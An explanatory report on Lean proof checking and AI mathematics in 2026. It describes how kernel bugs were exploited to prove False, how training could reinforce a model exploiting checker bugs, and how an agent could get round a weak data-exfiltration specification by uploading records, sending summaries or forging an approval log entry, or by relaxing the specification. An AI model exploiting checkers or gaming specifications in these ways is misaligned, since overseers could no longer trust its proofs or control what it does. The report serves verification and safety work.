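On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a disproof of the Collatz conjecture, written with AI assistance. The conjecture is that if you start from any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you always reach 1. Kumar's file had no `sorry` in it and Lean accepted it, but the disproof was invalid. Three days later Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of `False`, and the developers pushed a fix within an hour of his report (de Moura, 2026, *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*).

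The bug concerned types that refer to themselves inside another type, such as a tree whose branches form a list of smaller trees. To handle such a type, the kernel builds an auxiliary one. If the original had a parameter that its contents never mentioned, the kernel dropped that parameter from the auxiliary type before checking it. Someone could therefore put a malformed expression in that parameter and derive `False` from it. The elaborator would have rejected the expression, so the exploit needed a metaprogram to pass it directly to the kernel.

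More worryingly, the file had also passed nanoda, an independent kernel that Chris Bailey wrote in Rust. Nanoda did not have the same bug, but the version used, about a week old, had a different one. The proof put an expression that nanoda wrongly accepted in the spot that the official kernel never inspected. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence, though he can't rule out that the model had seen a public report of nanoda's bug. Checking with two kernels still made the exploit harder, since it needed two unrelated bugs at the same time, but only users with current versions of both benefited.

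More bugs followed, and AI found many of them. Six days before Gopinathan's report, the developers had fixed one that Patrick Hulin discovered with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026). Daniel Selsam of OpenAI used the company's internal models to look for others. One bug he found involved the kernel's record of expressions it had already found equal. The kernel grouped these expressions, so if it had found A equal to B and B equal to C, it treated A as equal to C. But its equality test sometimes fails to recognize equal expressions, so the grouping made results depend on the order of earlier tests. Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.1* (2026) records that an OpenAI agent used this to construct two different proofs of `False`.

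Nanoda caught both of those bugs but missed another one fixed in the same release, which concerned how the kernel decides whether something is a proposition. That release also fixed a flaw that required at least 18 gigabytes of free memory to exploit, and moved Lean to a newer arithmetic library because the old one could give wrong answers in rare cases.

Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?*, a commentary on the Collatz affair, points out that people have found such bugs in Isabelle and many other proof assistants too. The bugs cast little doubt on ordinary mathematics, because a number theorist is unlikely to write Kumar's metaprogram by accident, but an AI working against its users could write one deliberately. De Moura rejected suggestions to restrict metaprograms. An attacker could tamper with the compiled files instead, so the kernel has to reject malformed input whatever its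 source.

### Comparator and a crowd of kernels

A theorem can also mean something different from what it appears to say. For example, Lean lets a file redefine symbols. If a file defines `+` to always return 5, "2 + 2 = 5" is true in that file, and the kernel correctly accepts a proof of it. A bug in the elaborator could have a similar effect even if nobody intended it, since the kernel checks only what the elaborator passes to it.

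Comparator, which the Lean FRO dates to June 2026, deals with most of this by having the user write the theorem statement in a challenge file, with `sorry` in place of the proof. The AI submits a solution file with the same theorem and a proof. Comparator builds the solution inside a sandbox, exports the result, and checks the export outside the sandbox, where the AI's code can no longer run.

If Comparator approves a proof, the proof's statement matches the challenge exactly, including every definition it uses. Comparator would therefore reject a statement that relies on a redefined `+`. Approval also means that every kernel in use accepted the proof and that the proof relies only on permitted axioms. In `--paranoid` mode, Comparator uses several independent kernels. This is useful because the Collatz bug could be exploited even through Comparator, according to Lean Language Reference's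 *Lean 4.32.2* (2026).

The user still has to trust that Lean's logic is sound, that the sandbox and Comparator work correctly, and that no single bug affects all the kernels at once. The challenge file must also mean what its author thinks it means, which Comparator cannot check. An elaborator bug, for example, could garble the file before any comparison takes place. With some of the external checkers, a cautious user can print the statement in raw form, where custom notation cannot disguise it.

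Independent kernels help only if they work correctly, and the Lean Kernel Arena tests this publicly. Since April 2026 it has run each checker on a collection of valid and invalid proofs, and it ranks the checkers first by how many invalid proofs they wrongly accept. One test contains a version of the natural numbers whose induction rule has been corrupted so that it always returns the answer for zero. Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "nat-rec-rules"* explains that a checker will accept a proof of `False` if it compares the imported rule with itself instead of working out the correct rule and comparing the two.

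By late November 2026 the Arena had 36 checkers and 97 invalid proofs. Some of the checkers are written in COBOL, Fortran and TeX, so not all of them are meant for serious use. Nine of the 36 wrongly accepted at least one invalid proof. The official kernel and nanoda rejected all 97, partly because the tests include exploits from the summer that both kernels have since fixed. Their perfect scores don't guarantee that they would reject a new exploit.

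### What con-leche's theorem establishes

The obvious remedy is to prove the checker correct. Mario Carneiro has been working on this for years with lean4lean, a kernel written in Lean itself. *Lean4Lean* (2024) reports that the work had exposed one soundness bug, and de Moura expected the proof to be finished within a few months of October 2026. Lean4lean also had the Collatz bug, because Carneiro had ported the affected code from the official kernel and had not yet reached it in the proof.

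*Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes how Joachim Breitner of the Lean FRO developed con-leche, the first Lean kernel with a consistency proof. He began in July with a checker that would justify each of its own steps in set theory, but it was too slow. He then turned to con-leche, a checker written in Lean with a proof that it works in every case. Claude wrote both the program and the proof under Breitner's close supervision, but nobody has to trust Claude to use the checker.

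The theorem is that every environment con-leche accepts has a model in set theory. An environment is a complete collection of definitions, axioms and theorems, such as all of Mathlib. A model assigns a set to each type and each proposition in the environment, and makes every proof a member of the set for the proposition it proves. `False` corresponds to the empty set, which has no members, so no environment that con-leche accepts can contain a proof of `False`. This rules out programming mistakes like the one behind the Collatz disproof. It also answers doubts about Lean's logic, provided that set theory is consistent.

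The proof explicitly assumes that last condition. Lean's logic is slightly stronger than ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, so its models need extra axioms about inaccessible cardinals, which are infinities too large to construct from smaller ones. *Reflections on Trusting Lean* (2026) compares Lean with ZFC plus infinitely many of these cardinals. The assumption can't be removed, because Gödel showed that a consistent system of this strength can't prove its own consistency. A proof inside Lean about all of Lean therefore has to assume something that Lean can't prove. Few mathematicians worry about these axioms, and a contradiction in them would be major news well beyond computer science.

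The verification is also somewhat circular, because the official kernel checked con-leche's proof. If that kernel had an unknown bug that Claude's proof depended on, the theorem might be false. The Arena reduces this worry by including con-leche's own code among its tests, and nanoda accepts it too.

The theorem is about con-leche's source code, but the program that runs is the output of Lean's compiler, so a compiler bug could still let a bad proof through. To address this, Breitner produced con-ron, a translation of con-leche into Rust, with a Lean proof that the translation follows the same checking algorithm. De Moura reasons that the same bug is very unlikely to exist in both Lean's compiler and Rust's, so a proof that passes both con-leche and con-ron has strong protection against such bugs. The two kernels share one consistency proof, and a flaw in it would affect both, so a separate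 kernel like nanoda is still useful.

The theorem also doesn't guarantee that con-leche accepts every valid proof. In the Arena it made no mistakes, but it gave no verdict on three of the 97 invalid proofs and six of the 150 valid ones. One of those six was the code for Cedar, Amazon's language for writing permission rules, which is close to what people want from verified limits on AI agents. Anyone who wants to recheck Cedar's proofs has to use another kernel for now. Con-leche is faster than the official kernel, checking Mathlib in 17 minutes of processor time instead of 34.

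### The part that people still review

Everything a challenge file imports must be correct, and it usually imports Mathlib, so the check depends partly on Mathlib's reviewers. In this sense, the professional reviewers of the Mathlib Initiative, which Gerko's gift funds, are doing security work.

The amount of Lean code to check is growing. Mathlib had about 2.5 million lines in October 2026. Tau Ceti, a library in which AI writes the Lean code and humans set the goals, had passed 3 million about three months after its launch. Other AI systems review its contributions against published criteria. Buzzard trusts Mathlib because human experts have checked it, but he had met no one who claimed to have checked Tau Ceti's definitions of the sporadic groups, on which its statement of the classification of finite simple groups depends.

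One proposal for coping with the volume is to keep high standards for definitions and statements but relax them for proofs. This fits how Lean works, because a wrong definition changes the meaning of every theorem that uses it and the kernel doesn't detect the error, whereas an ugly proof is as valid as an elegant one. People would also have much less text to review with their limited time. In Tau Ceti's statement of the classification theorem, about 5,600 lines of definitions matter out of more than 250,000 that the file imports.

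Slow or brittle proofs are a problem mostly for Mathlib, where they are a burden for years because maintainers have to repair them when definitions or Lean itself change, and thousands of other projects have to compile them. Relaxed standards seem better suited to a library like Tau Ceti, or to a one-off proof about a particular program, than to Mathlib, though it could still relax some style rules without much risk.

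### Proofs from an adversary

Many ways of checking an AI system get weaker when the system works against them. A model that can tell a test from real use may behave well only in the test, and a persuasive model can get a human reviewer to overlook a gap in an argument. Neither trick works on Lean's kernel, which checks a proof term the same way no matter who wrote it. Greater skill at proving doesn't help a dishonest prover either, because a false statement has no valid proof. The prover can only attack the checker or exploit a badly chosen statement.

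For this reason, checking is the part of the funded work most directly useful to AI safety. Datasets and provers make AI better at mathematics, but they help safety only if somebody later applies them to a safety problem. A checker that withstands a hostile author already lets people use work from an AI that may be deceiving them, provided they can write down what they want proved.

The bugs of 2026 are the best argument against relying on Lean. A model good enough to prove hard theorems may also be good enough to find the next hole in the kernel. Breitner says he has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless somebody asked it to, though he has seen publicity stunts made to look that way. This is mildly reassuring, but a successful exploit would look like an ordinary proof until someone rechecked it. It is more reassuring that an attacker now has to get a false proof past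 several kernels, including some with a consistency proof, and that defenders can use the same models to hunt for bugs.

Mathematicians have already used these defences. In November 2026, Alpöge published an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis in Lean, and the people who rushed to check it used con-leche, which Claude had written a few weeks earlier.

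## How is ordinary mathematics translated into Lean, and how often does the meaning change?

No kernel can check whether a Lean statement means the same thing as the sentence it translates. Researchers have developed several tests for changes in meaning, but these are sometimes wrong, and people still usually make the final judgement.

### From an English sentence to a Lean statement

Autoformalizing a single theorem usually starts with a language model drafting a Lean version of the English statement, with `sorry` in place of the proof. Lean then compiles the draft to check that every name exists and the types match. If the draft fails, the model reads the error message and tries again, often after searching Mathlib for a definition it needs. The agent in *Beyond Compilation* (2026) works roughly this way.

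A draft that compiles is well formed but may still mean something different from the original. One way to check is back-translation, in which a second model translates the Lean into English without seeing the original, and someone compares the two English versions. This takes little effort, but the second model can hide a mistake by correcting it in the English. If the Lean looks like a famous theorem with one condition missing, the model may well describe the theorem with the condition included.

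If people have already written a Lean version they trust, Lean can check a proof that it and the new translation imply each other. But any two true theorems imply each other, so a strong enough prover could show that Fermat's Last Theorem is equivalent to 1 + 1 = 2 by proving both. The test therefore has to allow only short, routine steps, and it will fail to confirm some good translations. *Beyond Compilation* uses a test of this kind, called BEq, which certifies only some of the translations. The paper relies on AI judges and human reviewers for questions of meaning.

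An AI judge is a language model that compares the original statement with its Lean translation and gives a verdict. In *Understanding Tool-Augmented Agents for Lean Formalization* (2026), the judge grades each translation from 0 to 10, and a translation counts as faithful if it compiles and scores at least 9. The judge in *Reasoning without Gold Standards* (2026) first lists the original's conditions and conclusions separately. It treats an added condition or a weaker conclusion as a serious fault. It runs three times, and a translation is rejected if at least two runs find it unfaithful. Because the rules differ so much, the papers' percentages are not comparable.

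Most judges give one verdict for the whole statement, so a reader learns that something is wrong but not where. *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization* (2026) proposes linking each phrase of the English statement to the Lean code that expresses it and labelling each link as faithful or not. This would help most with statements that depend on thousands of lines of definitions.

Researchers usually check the judges against human reviewers. The annotators in *Reasoning without Gold Standards* see translations in random order, without knowing which method produced them or what any judge decided. They assess only whether the Lean code matches the source, so a faithful translation of a faulty argument passes.

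### One missing condition

Fermat's Last Theorem is that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Here is a plausible first attempt in Lean, adapted from an example on Buzzard's blog, Xena:

```
theorem fermat (n : ℕ) (hn : 3 ≤ n) (a b c : ℕ) :
    a ^ n + b ^ n ≠ c ^ n := by sorry
```

Lean compiles this, with a warning about the `sorry`, but the statement is false because the translation omitted the word "positive". `ℕ`, Lean's type of natural numbers, includes 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. *What did the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem formalize?* (Asher, 2026) reproduces the version that Anthropic's model proved, which has three more conditions: `(ha : 0 < a) (hb : 0 < b) (hc : 0 < c)`.

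Omitting "positive" is a fairly harmless mistake, because it makes the statement false and nobody can prove a false statement. The prover would fail or find the counterexample, and somebody would look at the statement again.

A mistake that makes the theorem weaker is worse. Suppose the translator added the condition that n is a multiple of 3 (`3 ∣ n`). The theorem would be true and much easier to prove, since it follows from the case n = 3, which mathematicians settled in the eighteenth century. Lean would accept the proof, and the theorem would still be named `fermat`. If the translator instead wrote two contradictory conditions, such as `3 ≤ n` and `n < 3`, the theorem would apply to no numbers and have a one-line proof. According to *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization*, systems that produce training data for AI theorem provers check for contradictory conditions.

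Changing a definition can weaken a theorem even if the theorem's text stays the same. Sphere packing is the problem of filling as much of space as possible with equal balls that do not overlap. In eight dimensions, the densest arrangement is called E8. *Progress in Formalizing Sphere Packing in Dimension 8* (Hariharan, Birkbeck and colleagues, 2026) states this as `SpherePackingConstant 8 = E8Packing.density`. The statement depends on a definition that gives each ball a radius of `S.separation / 2`, half the minimum distance between centres.

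Suppose a translator left out the `/ 2`. The balls would be twice as wide and would overlap, and in E8 they would cover the whole of space. E8 would then have a density of 1, the highest possible, so the theorem would be easy to prove. Its one-line statement would still be identical to that of a result that earned Maryna Viazovska a Fields Medal. An extra theorem stating that E8 has its true density, π⁴/384 or about 25%, would expose the mistake, because nobody could prove that theorem under the wrong definition.

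### How often the meaning changes

*ReForm* (2025) describes a system for translating mathematical statements into Lean and reports tests on two standard benchmarks, miniF2F, which consists mostly of competition problems, and ProofNet, which covers undergraduate mathematics. Human experts judged 86.1% of the translations correct on miniF2F and 69.4% on ProofNet.

The human-written Lean statements that come with these benchmarks were no better. *ReForm* found errors of meaning in 16.4% of miniF2F's and 38.5% of ProofNet's, though the statements are short and other groups had used them for years. A system that translates one of them correctly can lose marks for not matching a faulty reference, and a prover can get credit for proving something other than the intended problem. AI systems have become far better at writing Lean since *ReForm* appeared in October 2025, so its own error rate is a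 poor guide to the best current systems. The errors in the human-written statements are a better guide to how hard the task is for people.

AI judges gave *ReForm*'s translations average scores very close to those of the experts, 87.7% on miniF2F and 65.6% on ProofNet, which *ReForm* cites as support for automatic scoring. This support is weak because errors in opposite directions cancel out in an average. On the ConsistencyCheck benchmark, where the model only has to decide whether a given Lean statement matches the original, *ReForm* reports an error rate of about 14%.

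Suppose a judge made mistakes at that rate on 100 ProofNet translations, of which about 69 were good. It could reject nine good translations and accept five bad ones. It would then accept about 65 in total, only four fewer than the experts, but about one in thirteen of those would be wrong. That may be tolerable for training data, but not for a theorem that somebody intends to rely on.

Published agreement rates can also be too high. *Reasoning without Gold Standards* reports that its researchers finished writing the judge's instructions after measuring the judge's agreement with people. The examples used in that measurement may have shaped the instructions, so agreement on new examples could be lower.

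Outside benchmarks, a Lean file can differ from its paper by much more than a missing condition. OpenAI released 290 manuscripts with Lean code in October 2026, and according to Xena, the code for about 38 of them does not state the paper's main theorem. One manuscript claims a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in algebra that had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean file is the paper's Corollary 5.4. The corollary is an achievement in itself, and OpenAI never claimed that the file proved the conjecture. But a reader who saw "checked in Lean" next to the title could easily conclude that it did.

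Google DeepMind's *Formal Papers* is a public collection of research papers that AI has translated into Lean. According to its notice, Lean's kernel has checked every proof, but the match between each paper and its Lean statements is experimental and requires human verification.

### Translating a proof

Mistakes in translating a proof matter less than mistakes in translating a statement. Even if the Lean proof departs from the original argument, Lean's kernel still checks whether it proves the Lean statement. *Evaluating the Robustness of Proof Autoformalization in Lean 4* (2026) assesses the two translations separately. One judge sees the statement without the proof, another sees the proof without the statement, and Lean checks that the proof works. Other judges deal with small edits, such as a changed number.

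Any valid Lean proof is enough to show that a theorem is true. Checking whether a published argument holds up requires a Lean proof that follows the argument closely enough to fail where it fails. If a model repairs a gap in the argument and nobody records the repair, the resulting proof is valid but hides the gap.

In safety applications, usually only the statement has to be translated faithfully. An engineer who wants to know that a program meets its specification doesn't care which proof establishes it.

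### Three very large translations

In 2026, AI systems completed three formalizations that would have taken people years. The table gives the developers' own figures, from Math, Inc.'s *Completing the formal proof of higher-dimensional sphere packing* (2026), Anthropic and Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026).

| Theorem | AI system | Time | Lean code | What people supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
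| Sphere packing in dimensions 8 and 24 | Gauss, from the start-up Math, Inc. | 5 days for dimension 8, two weeks for dimension 24 | About 200,000 lines | Definitions, the dimension 8 statement, a detailed plan and part of the proof |
| Fermat's Last Theorem | Claude | 11 days | 13 million lines | The one-line statement and occasional advice on priorities |
| Classification of finite simple groups | Agents directed by Axiom | 24 days | 43.1 million lines | A plan of the proof and continuing direction |

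Sphere packing had the most human groundwork. Viazovska and Sidharth Hariharan, then an undergraduate, began the project in early 2024. They and their collaborators wrote the definitions, the main statement and a blueprint (a detailed plan of the proof). According to Hariharan and colleagues, Gauss expanded the code for dimension 8 from about 20,000 lines to 80,000, and a later clean-up cut it to 60,000. The team had expected to need six more months. Donors provided some of the funding behind this work. The AI for Math Fund supported autoformalization research at Viazovska's university in Lausanne, while the US defence research agency DARPA supported the development of Gauss.

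The maintainers of the Sphere Packing Project learned in January 2026 that Gauss had finished, and they reviewed its code before anyone announced the result. They confirmed that Gauss had not altered any of their definitions and had used only Lean's standard axioms. They briefly checked for metaprogramming tricks and ran `lean4checker`, a tool that replays finished proofs through the kernel. People had written the dimension 8 statement before Gauss started, so its meaning did not depend on the AI. There was less assurance about the meaning of the dimension 24 statement, because Gauss worked from the original paper alone.

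Gauss's proof was valid, but it proved trivial facts such as 4 = 2 + 2 as separate results and repeated the same arguments in many places. Hariharan and colleagues found that generating the proof was easier than cleaning it up, and they were still investigating how closely it followed the argument they had planned.

Fermat's Last Theorem was the last item on Freek Wiedijk's well-known list of 100 theorems to formalize, as Xena's *FLT* (2026) records. Claude's formalization followed a 1995 account of Andrew Wiles's proof, while Buzzard's unfinished project takes a more modern route. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* describes a team of Claude agents that wrote 29,511 intermediate theorems and reviewed one another's statements before trying to prove them, which caught several false ones. On the last day, one agent approved a false lemma because it had reasoned through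 a case instead of computing it. Another agent computed the case and found a counterexample before any agent had written a proof.

An intermediate theorem that is stated too strongly may be false and so impossible to prove, and one that is stated too weakly does not imply the next theorem. No later theorem depends on the final one, so an error that makes it too weak can go unnoticed. Anthropic's staff wrote the final theorem's one-line statement themselves, had Lean derive Mathlib's statement of Fermat's Last Theorem from it, and used Comparator to confirm the match with a reference file. These steps give about as much assurance as a translation can have.

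The intermediate theorems are less faithful than the final one, and they don't need to be. Claude proved several famous results, such as Ribet's theorem, only in the special cases that Fermat's Last Theorem requires, and the project's documentation warns against citing them as the general versions. Asher used AI agents to compare selected parts with the published papers. He found that some results covered only special cases and others used different definitions, but none of the differences he investigated revealed a mathematical error. Anyone reusing "Ribet's theorem" from Anthropic's files in another project would have to read it carefully first.

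The classification of finite simple groups is a complete list of the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. Roughly 100 mathematicians wrote the original proof, which is about 15,000 pages long. Translating it into Lean also served as a review of the literature, because Axiom's agents found 34 noteworthy places where the formal proof had to depart from the published record. The most substantial was in the argument for the Unbalanced Group Theorem. *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* (Cureton, Ilin and colleagues) describes the problem and the route the team took instead.

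The final statement is harder to trust than Fermat's because it depends on thousands of lines of definitions in Tau Ceti that Buzzard has not found anyone to vouch for. He thinks the strongest evidence for the statement is that Axiom's system proved it. The proof is good evidence against some mistakes. The theorem says that every finite simple group is on the list, so if a faulty definition had put the wrong group in place of the Monster, the largest of the 26 exceptional groups, the real Monster would be missing and the theorem would be false. The proof is poor evidence against definitions that are too broad, because a list with extra groups would still be complete, and a definition that every group satisfied would make the theorem trivial.

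In November 2026 Axiom released a translation of the Stacks Project, a reference work on algebraic geometry of about 7,500 pages, into about 16 million lines of Lean. Permanent tags link the Lean declarations to the original text, according to Axiom's *The Stacks Project, formalized in Lean*. The tags let an algebraic geometer compare the two versions, but they don't show that the translation is faithful.

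### Safety requirements have no reference version

Turning a safety requirement into a specification is also a translation from ordinary language into Lean, and most of the safeguards that worked for Fermat's Last Theorem are missing. Suppose a company requires that its AI agent never send customer records outside the company without a manager's approval. A first draft might be:

```
∀ m ∈ emailsSent agent, hasRecord m → approved m
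```

The draft requires approval for every email the agent sends that contains a customer record. Lean will compile it once someone defines the four names. But the draft covers only email, so the agent could upload the records to a website. If `hasRecord` looks for exact copies, the agent could email a summary without approval. If `approved` only checks for a note in a log, the agent could write the note itself. Each gap makes the specification easier to meet, so Lean would accept a proof without revealing the problem.

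A safety specification is always a final theorem, so no later proof relies on it and could reveal that it is too weak. If it is too strong, the proof fails, and engineers, unlike number theorists, can either fix the program or relax the specification. Relaxing it is often less work. An AI agent instructed to complete the proof has the same choice.

There is usually no reference version either. Anthropic could compare its statement with one Mathlib's maintainers had approved, but nobody keeps an equivalent library of safety requirements, so a proof of equivalence is impossible. Back-translation and AI judges can still be used, with the error rates described above. Mathematics has a similar problem with open conjectures that use advanced concepts. A proposed Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture, one of the Millennium Prize problems, depends on more than 10,000 lines beyond Mathlib, according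 to Xena, and nobody has a proof that could serve as evidence that the statement is correct. But geometers at least agree on what the Hodge conjecture means. The company may never have decided whether a summary of a record counts as a record, and until it does, the Lean has no settled meaning to match.

Writing small test theorems, like the one giving E8's density as π⁴/384, is probably the most useful habit safety engineers can borrow from mathematicians. The company could have Lean prove that the specification rules out each of several forbidden actions, such as an upload, a summary and a forged approval, and that it allows an ordinary email. In the sorting task that Bursuc and colleagues examined, the example of a correct answer would have exposed the empty-list program if it had been a theorem instead of a comment.

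Such tests catch only the mistakes that somebody thought of. Mathlib's definitions are also protected by the thousands of later theorems that use them, because a wrong definition sooner or later makes one of those theorems impossible to prove. A safety specification that one company writes for one product gets almost none of this protection, but specifications could get some of it if several projects shared them and built further proofs on them.

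## How does Lean make AI systems more capable?

During training, Lean checks a model's proofs, and the training procedure makes proofs like the correct ones more likely. After training, when a model works on a hard problem, Lean catches mistakes before the model builds on them. Training with Lean's feedback produced AlphaProof's Olympiad result in 2024. Checking work in progress now seems to matter at least as much, and it works with general-purpose models not built for theorem proving.

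### Learning from Lean's verdicts

In reinforcement learning, a system tries something, receives a score called the reward, and becomes more likely to repeat whatever scored well. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, describes theorem proving in these terms. The setup resembles a board game in which the position consists of the facts proved so far and the current goal, and each move is a tactic. The reward is 1 if the proof is correct and 0 if it isn't.

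Suppose the goal is to prove that n × (n + 1) is even for every natural number n. The tactic `induction n` replaces this with two smaller goals. One is that 0 × 1 is even, which one more tactic can prove. The other is that (n + 1) × (n + 2) is even, assuming that n × (n + 1) is. The model might rewrite this product as n × (n + 1) + 2 × (n + 1), a sum of two even numbers. If it tries a tactic that doesn't apply, Lean returns an error at once, and the model can back up and try another. When no goals remain, the proof is complete, and training makes the model more likely to choose the tactics that led there.

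OpenAI built an early version of this loop in 2022. According to *Solving (some) formal math olympiad problems*, the company's prover searched for proofs in Lean, added each proof it found to its training data, and searched again with the improved model. The prover learned to solve a range of high-school competition problems, including two adapted from the International Mathematical Olympiad.

Training stalls if the problems are too hard. If a model proves a theorem once in a thousand attempts, ten thousand attempts yield about ten proofs to learn from, and its success rate should rise. If its chance is one in a trillion, ten thousand attempts will almost certainly yield none, and the model learns nothing about which attempts came closest. Developers therefore need an enormous supply of formal problems, many only slightly harder than those the model can already solve.

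A common alternative is to set problems with known numerical answers and reward the model for matching them. This is easy to do, but it ignores the reasoning. A model that simplifies 16/64 by crossing out the sixes gets the correct answer, 1/4, so the reward reinforces a bad method. Matching answers also doesn't work when the task is to prove something, because there is no number to compare. A mathematician would spot faulty reasoning in both cases but can't check millions of attempts, whereas Lean can.

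Lean's weakness as a source of rewards is that training reinforces any proof Lean accepts, even an invalid one. Over millions of attempts, a model may well find a bug in the checker, such as the kernel bugs of summer 2026, and training would then reinforce exploiting it. AI companies therefore have their own reasons to want those bugs fixed.

### AlphaProof

Google DeepMind announced AlphaProof in July 2024 and published its method in *Nature* in November 2025. The announcement, *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024), describes AlphaProof as a language model combined with AlphaZero, the algorithm that had earlier taught itself chess, shogi and Go.

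People had written far too little Lean to supply such a system with problems, so DeepMind collected about a million problems in ordinary language and adapted its Gemini model to translate them into Lean. Ju and Dong (2026), in *AI for Mathematics*, report that the translator wrote multiple versions of each problem, totaling 80 million formal statements.

Many of those translations were probably unfaithful, but this does little harm in training. AlphaProof tried to both prove and disprove each statement, and Lean checked its attempts against the statement as written, so the reward was correct even for a mistranslated problem. Autoformalization was therefore useful for training AI long before it was accurate enough for stating safety requirements.

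The model at the centre of AlphaProof has 3 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, which is small for a language model. According to Ju and Dong, DeepMind first trained it on 300 billion tokens, or fragments of text, and then on 300,000 examples that each paired a position in a proof with a tactic to use there. Finally, DeepMind trained it on the 80 million statements using reinforcement learning.

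During a search, the model suggests tactics and estimates how promising each position is, so that the search can concentrate on the better ones. Without this guidance, there would soon be too many possibilities to explore. With ten plausible tactics at every step, there are 10²⁰ possible sequences of twenty steps.

For the hardest problems, AlphaProof kept training during the contest. It generated variations of the problem, proved the ones it could, and learned from those proofs until it found a full solution. For a theorem about all whole numbers, a variation might cover only the even ones or ask for a weaker bound. When the original problem is too hard, every attempt at it earns a reward of 0, but AlphaProof can prove some of the variations and learn techniques from them that the original may need.

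At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, people translated the six problems into Lean by hand. AlphaProof, which was trained in Lean, solved two algebra problems and one number theory problem, including the hardest problem of the contest, which only five contestants solved. Its companion AlphaGeometry 2, which has its own geometry engine, solved the geometry problem within 19 seconds of receiving the translation. Neither system solved the two combinatorics problems. Each solution earned the full seven points, so the systems scored 28 out of 42, one point short of gold, with 21 of those points coming from AlphaProof.

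The comparison with human medallists makes DeepMind's systems look somewhat better than they were. Contestants get two sessions of four and a half hours each, while the systems solved one problem within minutes and needed up to three days for others.

### What Mathlib contributes

Mathlib has been the main collection of human-written Lean proofs, and each proof can be split into training examples that show which tactic to use at each step. In its AlphaProof announcement, DeepMind thanked the contributors to Lean and Mathlib, "without whom AlphaProof wouldn't have been possible".

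Mathlib's importance as raw training data has probably declined since then. Even AlphaProof used 300,000 examples only as a starting point, then learned from 80 million machine-written statements. Ju and Dong describe another prover, ABEL, which used only 244 formal statements for reinforcement learning and still performed about as well as the best systems of its time. AI systems now write more Lean than people do. Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem alone is about five times as long as Mathlib.

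Mathlib's definitions are harder to replace. Nobody can ask an AI system to prove a theorem in Lean until someone has defined the objects the theorem is about. The Riemann hypothesis, for example, concerns the zeta function, which takes a complex number (a number with a real and an imaginary part) and returns another. Mathlib defines the function and states the hypothesis in a few lines:

```
def RiemannHypothesis : Prop :=
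  ∀ (s : ℂ) (_ : riemannZeta s = 0)
    (_ : ¬∃ n : ℕ, s = -2 * (n + 1)) (_ : s ≠ 1), s.re = 1 / 2
```

This means that if the zeta function is zero at `s`, then the real part of `s` is 1/2, with some exceptions. The second condition excludes −2, −4, −6 and so on, where mathematicians have long known that the function is zero. Without it, the statement would be false. The third excludes 1, where the function is undefined but Lean has to assign it a value. Experts in Lean and number theory had examined the statement before any AI proved it, so when a proof arrived, nobody had to argue about what it proved.

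A prover can reuse Mathlib's theorems only if it can find the ones it needs. Ju and Dong call this search "often the primary bottleneck" in automated theorem proving. In their example, a prover must determine whether the columns of a matrix are linearly independent, meaning that none is a combination of the others. The theorem it should use may be worded differently, in terms of square matrices with a non-zero determinant. Search tools such as LeanSearch therefore match the meaning of a query instead of its words. Duplicated and badly named theorems make the search harder, so the reviewers funded by Gerko's gift indirectly help AI provers as well as mathematicians.

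### From specialist provers to general models

AI systems have improved quickly on competition problems since AlphaProof. The table compares their results, including two from 2025 that did not use Lean. The Putnam is an annual competition for undergraduates in the United States and Canada, and Paul Erdős was a Hungarian mathematician who left many unsolved problems.

| System | Problems | Result | Form of the proofs |
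|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 | Olympiad, July 2024 | 28 of 42 points | Lean, plus a geometry engine |
| Harmonic's Aristotle | Olympiad, July 2025 | Gold-medal level | Lean, plus a geometry solver |
| OpenAI's experimental model | Olympiad, July 2025 | 35 of 42 points | Ordinary language |
| Google's Gemini Deep Think | Olympiad, July 2025 | 35 of 42 points | Ordinary language |
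| Seed-Prover 1.5 | Putnam, December 2025 | 11 of 12 problems | Lean |
| AxiomProver | Putnam, December 2025 | 12 of 12 problems | Lean |
| Numina-Lean-Agent | Putnam, December 2025 | 12 of 12 problems | Lean |
| AlphaProof Nexus | Open Erdős problems, May 2026 | 9 of 353 problems | Lean |

These systems rely more on planning in ordinary language than AlphaProof did. Aristotle drafts a proof as a series of lemmas (smaller intermediate theorems), translates them into Lean, and revises the ones that fail. *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026) explains that Aristotle and several other provers first write `sorry` in place of each lemma's proof. Lean can then confirm that the lemmas together imply the theorem before the system tries to prove them.

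Numina-Lean-Agent needed much less specialized machinery. Its core is Claude Code, a general-purpose coding agent, connected to a theorem search engine, a second language model and Lean. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) records that it solved all twelve Putnam problems, one more than Seed-Prover 1.5, a model trained specifically to work with such tools. AxiomProver was the first to report a perfect score.

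DeepMind tested more directly how much the specialized parts matter by building four versions of a system called AlphaProof Nexus (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues, 2026, *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*). The simplest is a loop in which Gemini 3.1 Pro writes a proof, Lean compiles it, and Gemini uses the error messages to revise it. When an attempt ends unfinished, Gemini adds notes on what it learned, and the next attempt starts from there. Several copies of the loop run independently.

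The most elaborate version can also send individual goals to AlphaProof, which returns a proof, a disproof or a failure. It also keeps a shared pool of partial proofs. A cheaper model ranks these by how promising they look, and new attempts start mostly from the higher-ranked ones.

The team ran the elaborate version on 353 open Erdős problems, and it solved nine at a cost of a few hundred dollars each. It then ran the other versions on those nine. The simple loop also solved all nine, though it cost more on the hardest. AlphaProof, which was trained on 80 million problems, saved money but was not essential. Because the other versions ran only on problems the elaborate version had already solved, the comparison can't show whether the simple loop would have solved any of the other 344.

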